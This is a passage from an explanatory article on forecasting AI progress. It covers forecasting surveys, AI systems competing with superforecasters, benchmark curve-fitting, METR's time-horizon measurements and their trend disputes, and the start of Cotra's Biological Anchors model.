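| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
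| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column covers the minority of respondents who gave a range as well as a single number. They were all forecasting the same outcome on each question, so the low figure for revenue could reflect one exceptional year as easily as general overconfidence. The OSWorld figure may refer to an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later raised to 72.6%.

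The benchmark forecasts look very good, but some were partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% almost exactly matched the result because the two errors offset each other.

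Faulty starting values explain some of the misses. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, disclose that the organisers told respondents the best score on Cybench was 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from the correct starting value and halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned from o3's reported 71.7%, but that was the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%, so a final result of 88% required a larger gain than o3's score suggested.

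Revenue was harder to forecast than benchmark scores, partly because it has no upper limit and respondents had little data on it. For OpenAI, by far the largest of the three companies, the form listed only four past figures and the company's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Adding something for the other two companies to that projection gives a total near the median forecast of $16 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year, far faster than many respondents had assumed. The same respondents overestimated public concern, so their forecasts weren't too low for everything outside the laboratory.

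Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Apart from the persuasion category, which OpenAI dropped, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three questions resolved yes. The Brier score of the medians is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

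which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. But the score depends heavily on one ruling. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question couldn't be resolved, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. The organisers later scored it as a yes. Without that question the Brier score is 0.14, which looks respectable.

The CBRN forecasts were low partly because many respondents focused on half of the criteria. They argued that AI models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI agrees. But a model could also earn the higher rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did.

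AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tentatively concludes that the world is "naively" roughly on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, because the median respondent expected it then and was about right on benchmarks. The survey's own results weaken this argument, since respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree on next year's scores can also disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they differ on how much those scores matter.

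The second round, for 2026, closed to entries on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. One forecaster's predictions for 2026 suggest that cautious forecasts may again prove too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster recalls expecting the longest time horizon at 50% reliability to grow from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but a month later the forecaster considered even the 24-hour prediction too low.

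### Predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

State of AI Report publishes the original wording of its predictions and a reason for each grade, so anyone can check the grading. Some grades look generous. Its *AI predictions for 2027* includes a 2021 prediction that small image-recognition models would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and records a hit for a model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Other grades are strict. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies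 would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

The State of AI Report says the most common fault in its predictions was timing that was too early or too late. In 2023 it predicted that a group would spend over $1 billion training a single model, but this hadn't happened a year later. With half credit included, it scored 75% on products and company behaviour and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though the last two categories have only four graded predictions each. Commercial use of AI agents came more slowly than the report predicted. In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through agents and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion, but it found evidence for neither.

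A hit rate of 48% would show great insight if the predicted events normally happen one time in ten, but it would be worse than chance if they normally happen four times in five. The authors consider most of their predictions unlikely, which is plausible for many of them, but they didn't write down how unlikely. Their calibration is equally hard to judge, because the published record would be the same whatever probabilities they had in mind. If they had privately given every prediction an 80% chance, their Brier score would be 0.35, counting partial hits as misses, which is much worse than the score for a constant 50%. If they had given each one 48%, they would have been perfectly calibrated.

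One of the nine open predictions for the coming year is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and computing power. The full text of another is "AGI 2027," which graders will have to interpret before they can judge whether it came true.

### Community dates for general AI

On Metaculus, anyone can revise a forecast at any time, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent answers. Its questions about general AI are still open, so for now the forecasts show only how opinion changes. In February 2026, the median forecast was February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI", according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed medians of August 2028 and October 2032, respectively.

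The nearer date moved six months later over about five months, so the expected wait stayed at roughly two years. The further date moved nine months earlier. Forecasters may have become more confident about AI in general without expecting anyone to meet the easier question's detailed criteria any sooner.

### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers now put the same kinds of questions to AI systems, partly because AI forecasts are cheaper. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

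The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the main ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. All the questions are still unresolved when the systems answer them.

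The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Institute extended the trend in the best models' scores and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before the projected date and well inside the interval.

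Parity here means that the test failed to detect a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but a system somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters could easily produce them too.

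AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on the dataset questions, where they benefit from being able to look up large amounts of data. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the Institute considers a better test of judgement. But forecasters on these questions can see the market's current price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that repeated the price would have ranked with them, so a tie on market questions is weak evidence of independent judgement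 on either side.

Another objection is that the comparison was unfair to the models. A reader of the October results complained that the Institute had compared single models with the median of a crowd, and the 2022 tournament showed that taking a median can improve accuracy a great deal. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

Metaculus's own comparison, FutureEval, scores a team of AI systems against a team of human professionals. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the AI team's score is

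100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20, roughly the score for forecasting 57% when the professionals forecast 70%. In the early 2026 tournament, Metaculus recorded an average of −1.25 over 99 questions, equivalent to forecasting 69% instead of 70%. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could have been luck. Their lead was even smaller in the summer round.

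The AI systems look much worse in the individual rankings from early 2026, where nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system. Both results can be true if combining forecasts helped the AI systems more than it helped the professionals. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their individual forecasts may already have contained much of the group's knowledge. The professionals also had three days for each question, while the AI systems had an hour and a half.

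When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. It based this projection on models using the same standard prompt, but the team that nearly tied with the professionals consisted of the best custom-built systems. The near tie therefore doesn't show that the projected date is too late.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four companies that had raised over $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewarded staying closest to the truth for longest, which favours a system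 that can revise its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with one of the competing companies, had already compared such contests to exhibition matches. Its author thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now considers it close to them.

### Leakage in backtests

Developers backtest their forecasting systems on past events so they don't have to wait months to learn whether a change has helped. But a language model's training text may include reports of the outcomes, which is a less obvious version of the problem of a person remembering them. Telling the model to ignore this information does not solve the problem.

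Information can also leak through search. A developer may restrict a search to articles published before a certain date, but websites update old pages and search engines sometimes record the wrong date. A safe backtest needs a model whose training ended before the events and a stored copy of the news as it stood at the time.

A few leaked answers can change a conclusion. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for their AI system on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. If the system had been only as good as the crowd, seeing the answers to three or four typical questions would have produced the whole lead. Other researchers suggested that answers may have leaked through search, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on different questions failed. The lead also appeared only after Phan and colleagues recalibrated the system's forecasts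 but not the crowd's.

Questions that are still open avoid this problem, so live results from ForecastBench and Metaculus deserve more weight than a better score in a backtest. However, researchers mostly learn about short-term forecasts this way.

### Conditional questions, long horizons and AI itself

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are mainly those with the shortest horizons. Forecasting gets harder over longer horizons, even for skilled forecasters. 2015 research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

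People's accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts. For example, a government considering a limit on AI training wants to know what would happen with the limit and without it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

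An accurate conditional forecast can still be misleading about a policy's effect. Suppose governments tend to restrict AI training after a serious accident. A forecaster could then correctly expect more accidents in years with restrictions, even though the restrictions prevent some of them. To estimate the policy's effect, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in the policy. Nobody can rerun history to check the estimate, so the Institute is using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision.

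AI progress is hard to forecast even over short periods. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. The blog counts this among a series of forecasts that were too low. One explanation is that AI capabilities rise together, so these misses amount to a single error, and future errors could go in either direction.

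The other explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Metaculus builds this habit into its own AI forecasters by prompting them to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for elections and petrol prices, but it will keep producing forecasts that are too low in a field that changes quickly. The Institute's staff doubted that developers could fix this by telling a system to assume rapid progress, because in their experience the system then raises all its numbers without working out what rapid progress would imply.

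## Extrapolation from benchmark scores and task lengths

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament struggled to beat the rule "extend the current trend". Applying that rule to AI requires choosing which trend to extend, and different choices give different forecasts. The main candidates are the score on one benchmark, a combined score estimated from many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

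### An S-curve through one benchmark

Scores on a new benchmark tend to stay near zero while the test is too hard for every model, then rise quickly, then level off near the maximum. The logistic function has this S shape:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

It is close to 0 when x is very negative, 0.5 when x = 0, and close to 1 when x is large. A forecaster collects the best score at each date t and finds the values of k and t₀ that bring the curve closest to the points:

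score(t) = σ(k(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50%, and k controls how steeply it rises. Taking log-odds turns the S-curve into a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = k(t − t₀)

Suppose the best score was 20% a year ago and is 50% today. The log-odds have risen from −1.39 to 0, so the logistic curve's growth rate, k, is 1.39 per year. The curve gives 80% next year and 94% the year after. A straight line through the raw scores would also give 80% next year, but 110% the year after.

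The method works badly when scores are near zero because a few lucky answers change the slope. Suppose the best model solved one of a benchmark's 100 problems last year and this year's best model solved two. The fitted curve would reach 50% in five and a half years. If this year's model had solved four, the curve would reach 50% in a little over two years. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024, just before OpenAI's o3 raised it more than tenfold.

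Near the maximum score, models differ little, and faulty questions account for more of the difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, while guessing on a four-option test earns about 25%. A forecaster can add a floor and a ceiling to the formula, but can rarely tell from the data where the ceiling is until models reach it. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 88% is already close to the ceiling, but a forecaster who fixes the ceiling at 100% will still predict 12 more points of improvement.

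An S-curve for one benchmark can therefore forecast when that benchmark will saturate, but not what models will do afterwards, because scores level off due to the limits of the test rather than of the models.

### One score from many benchmarks

When one benchmark saturates, a harder one is often in its steep part, so researchers can follow progress for longer by linking benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, do this with a relative of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

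score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Statisticians call C a latent score because nobody observes it directly. C is the number that best fits the model's results.

In an invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 2 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 0.5. It scores 27% on the harder one, so that benchmark's difficulty is 1. Model Y has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 1.5. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on the easier benchmark.

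Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since those models do little to link the benchmarks. They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimizing the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

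On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the scores to rise steadily over time, but the result depends on the assumed logistic shape. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive.

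A forecast of "4.4 units" means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues translated the scores into time horizons:

50% time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The capability score predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to test. If the score rises by 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues give the same figure in a footnote, but five months in their main text.

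*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a four-month doubling time requires the ECI to rise about 15 points a year.

Small errors in a latent score become large errors when the score is converted to hours. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to 4.4 units in October 2028 and translate this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours. Any forecast in weeks should state whether it means working weeks or calendar weeks.

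A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If companies concentrate on coding, an index with many coding benchmarks will rise faster than one with few. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because almost every model scores near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard they are.

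Latent scores can help researchers detect changes in the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to report on the company's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

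The cause matters to anyone extending the faster trend. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explained about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because, according to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

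### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1 on one scale, which no single benchmark can do. The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

To measure how long tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

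An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating. Next, METR fits a logistic curve for each model. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The chance is 50% when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

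p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β = 1, but only 7.5 minutes if β = 0.5. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

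A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an AI agent works on it. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

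To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws random samples of task families, then of tasks within each family, then of attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

The last step is the trend. METR takes the models that were the best when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

ln h = a + b × (release date)

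The doubling time is ln 2 / b. In March 2025 METR found that it was about seven months for models released since 2019.

### How the trend depends on the tasks and the period

In January 2026 METR published a revised version, TH1.1, with 228 tasks. These are some of its estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
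| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

The new tasks changed the growth rate as well as the horizons. METR gives these doubling times for the old suite, TH1, and the new one:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
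| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly differs partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2023, the new suite lowered the estimate of GPT-4's horizon and raised that of GPT-5's, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

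These rates lead to very different forecasts. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, 7-fold at 131 days and 17-fold at 89 days. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* summarized the January update as tenfold growth a year, which is within this range. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

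### A backtest of the seven-month trend

The trend that METR published in March 2025 can be tested on later models. A natural starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with its 60 minutes in the January 2026 table. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. Seven months is about 213 days, so the projection is

60 × 2^(273/213) ≈ 146 minutes

The measured horizon was 320 minutes, a little over twice the projection of roughly 150 minutes (158 with METR's more exact doubling time of 196 days). Extending the trend helped a lot, since a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of more than five. But the horizon doubled about every 113 days, which on a log scale is about 1.9 times the projected pace.

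The confidence intervals make this result less certain. Applying the same growth to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval gives 78 to 258 minutes, which overlaps with Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If the two measurements had independent errors, the miss would be about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could explain. But METR tested both models on the same suite, so some errors probably affected both and cancel out in the ratio, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

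The projection is too low whichever version of the data is used. The older suite gives 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 for Opus 4.5, so the projection is again too low by a factor of about two. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the January table, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring the January figure for Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes, still above the projection.

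METR calculated the faster rates in the January table from data that included Opus 4.5, so they don't count as predictions of this result. They also don't all fit it well. Starting from 60 minutes, the 131-day rate gives about 250 minutes and the 89-day rate gives about 500.

A fairer test uses rates that people stated beforehand. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR said in its original report that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, though only six data points supported this. Those rates would have given about 210 to 480 minutes, and the outcome fell within that range. METR had sensibly put more weight on the longer record.

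In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for that year at about 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. GPT-5 then had a horizon of 138 minutes on the older suite. Extrapolating from there to Opus 4.5's release gives about 240 minutes at the 135-day rate and about 200 at the seven-month rate. The measured horizon was 289 minutes. The faster rate was closer, but the interval for Opus 4.5 on that suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the test barely distinguishes the two rates. Expectations could also be too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's.

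### When models outgrow the suite

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* recalls the January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour task length by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

The central estimate is far above the old trend and suggests a sharp acceleration, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old trend, a seven-month doubling time, would have taken the horizon from 320 minutes to about 6.8 hours by then. That is inside the interval, so the measurement doesn't rule out the old trend.

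The interval was wide because METR needs both successes and failures to locate a model's horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. This left little evidence for an upper limit, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

The suite had contained few long tasks for some time. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older version had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a lot. The January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

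On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

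A second-hand figure for the new doubling time is about 110 days (3.6 months), which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. This is between the TH1.1 rates since 2023 and since 2024, so it would continue the faster recent trend rather than speed it up further.

Errors in estimated human task times can change the calculated doubling time. Suppose the horizon appears to grow from 1 hour to 32 hours in 18 months. That is five doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If the estimators had put the longest tasks at twice their true length, the horizon would really have grown to only 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every 4.5 months. Such errors are hard to detect without paying people to spend days on each task.

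### Exponential growth or an S-curve

An exponential trend in time horizons can't continue forever, and some researchers think the data already show it ending. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

h(date) = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. The time horizon has no built-in maximum, so a plateau in it would be more significant than one in a benchmark score. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing for months.

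The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the S-curve partly because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has only two. Ge and colleagues also chose those parameters to minimize the error in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of five minutes is small relative to GPT-5's horizon but many times GPT-2's, which was a matter of seconds.

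Ge and colleagues also measured the error on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curve. They acknowledge this limitation, attribute it to the small number of models, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

The S-curve can be tested against later models. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, here June 2025. The best models released just before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the older suite, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that, though its interval was too wide to be conclusive. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. The simple S-curve therefore seems to have failed within about three months of the last model in its data.

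The broader argument survives this failure. Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which the horizon depends on two technologies that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without extended reasoning. "Reasoning" is the benefit of training a model to work through problems step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its inflection point in June 2026.

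Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, evenly spaced in time, can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, the long straight line on METR's chart is a series of separate advances, and extending it assumes that another advance will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible. The disagreement is about whether new methods will keep coming, and a curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether they will.

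METR defends the exponential by saying that it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. When an S-curve is at 5% of its ceiling, the exponential it resembles is only about 5% higher. At 27%, the exponential is 1.4 times as high as the S-curve, a gap still smaller than the uncertainty in most individual horizons. A slowdown could therefore begin well before it showed in the measurements. In its 2025 study, METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential, and both fitted much worse.

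### What a minute of human time is worth

Another dispute is over the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and AI difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and combined it with item response theory.

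The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian also scored his horizons with proper scoring rules on data he had held back from the fit, and they predicted results better. This is a stronger test than the in-sample comparison in the S-curve study.

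GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour, so much of the growth between them was across the flat stretch, where a modest gain in ability adds many minutes. The growth from 60 to 320 minutes during 2025 was beyond that stretch. The flat stretch therefore doesn't explain why the seven-month projection was too low, and progress in 2025 may have been more impressive compared with earlier years than it looks when measured in minutes.

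Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the line on a log scale would move up without changing slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

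The pseudonymous author used AI to write nearly all the code, so the exact figures need an independent check, but the main result agrees with the mathematics. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious because it would make the doubling time wrong. For example, if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones. The author couldn't test this without more data from METR.

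METR thinks the people it hires probably take longer on its tasks than professionals would at work, because they know little about each task beforehand, like new hires or freelancers. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee who knows the project does in a day. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

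Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR measured human times on a small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR concedes much of the objection about realism. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. The gap between performance on such tasks and on real work can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on only 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

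Witkin's objections are stronger against forecasts about jobs than against forecasts of the next model's score on similar tasks. The horizon is also weak evidence about multi-agent systems, because none of the tasks in METR's original suite required an agent to cooperate or compete with another autonomous agent. METR expected such interaction to make tasks harder.

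## Models and scenarios that put dates on milestones

To get a date for a milestone from a trend, a forecaster must first decide what level the trend has to reach. Timeline models combine that threshold with assumptions about what could speed progress up or slow it down. Scenarios turn the result into a dated story that readers can compare with events month by month.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known early model, the Biological Anchors report, in 2020. She treated the arrival of AGI as a question of how much computation developers need to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. If the computation available to them grows at a steady rate, then

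years to wait = log(amount required / amount available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Better algorithms need less computation to get the same result. The growth factor is therefore for "effective" computation, and it equals the growth in actual computation multiplied by the improvement in algorithms.

Nobody knows how much computation AGI requires, so Cotra used several guesses from biology. A low guess was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and a very high one was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted the guesses and combined them into one distribution.

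This simplified version uses invented requirements and weights. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and actual computation grows 3.6-fold a year.

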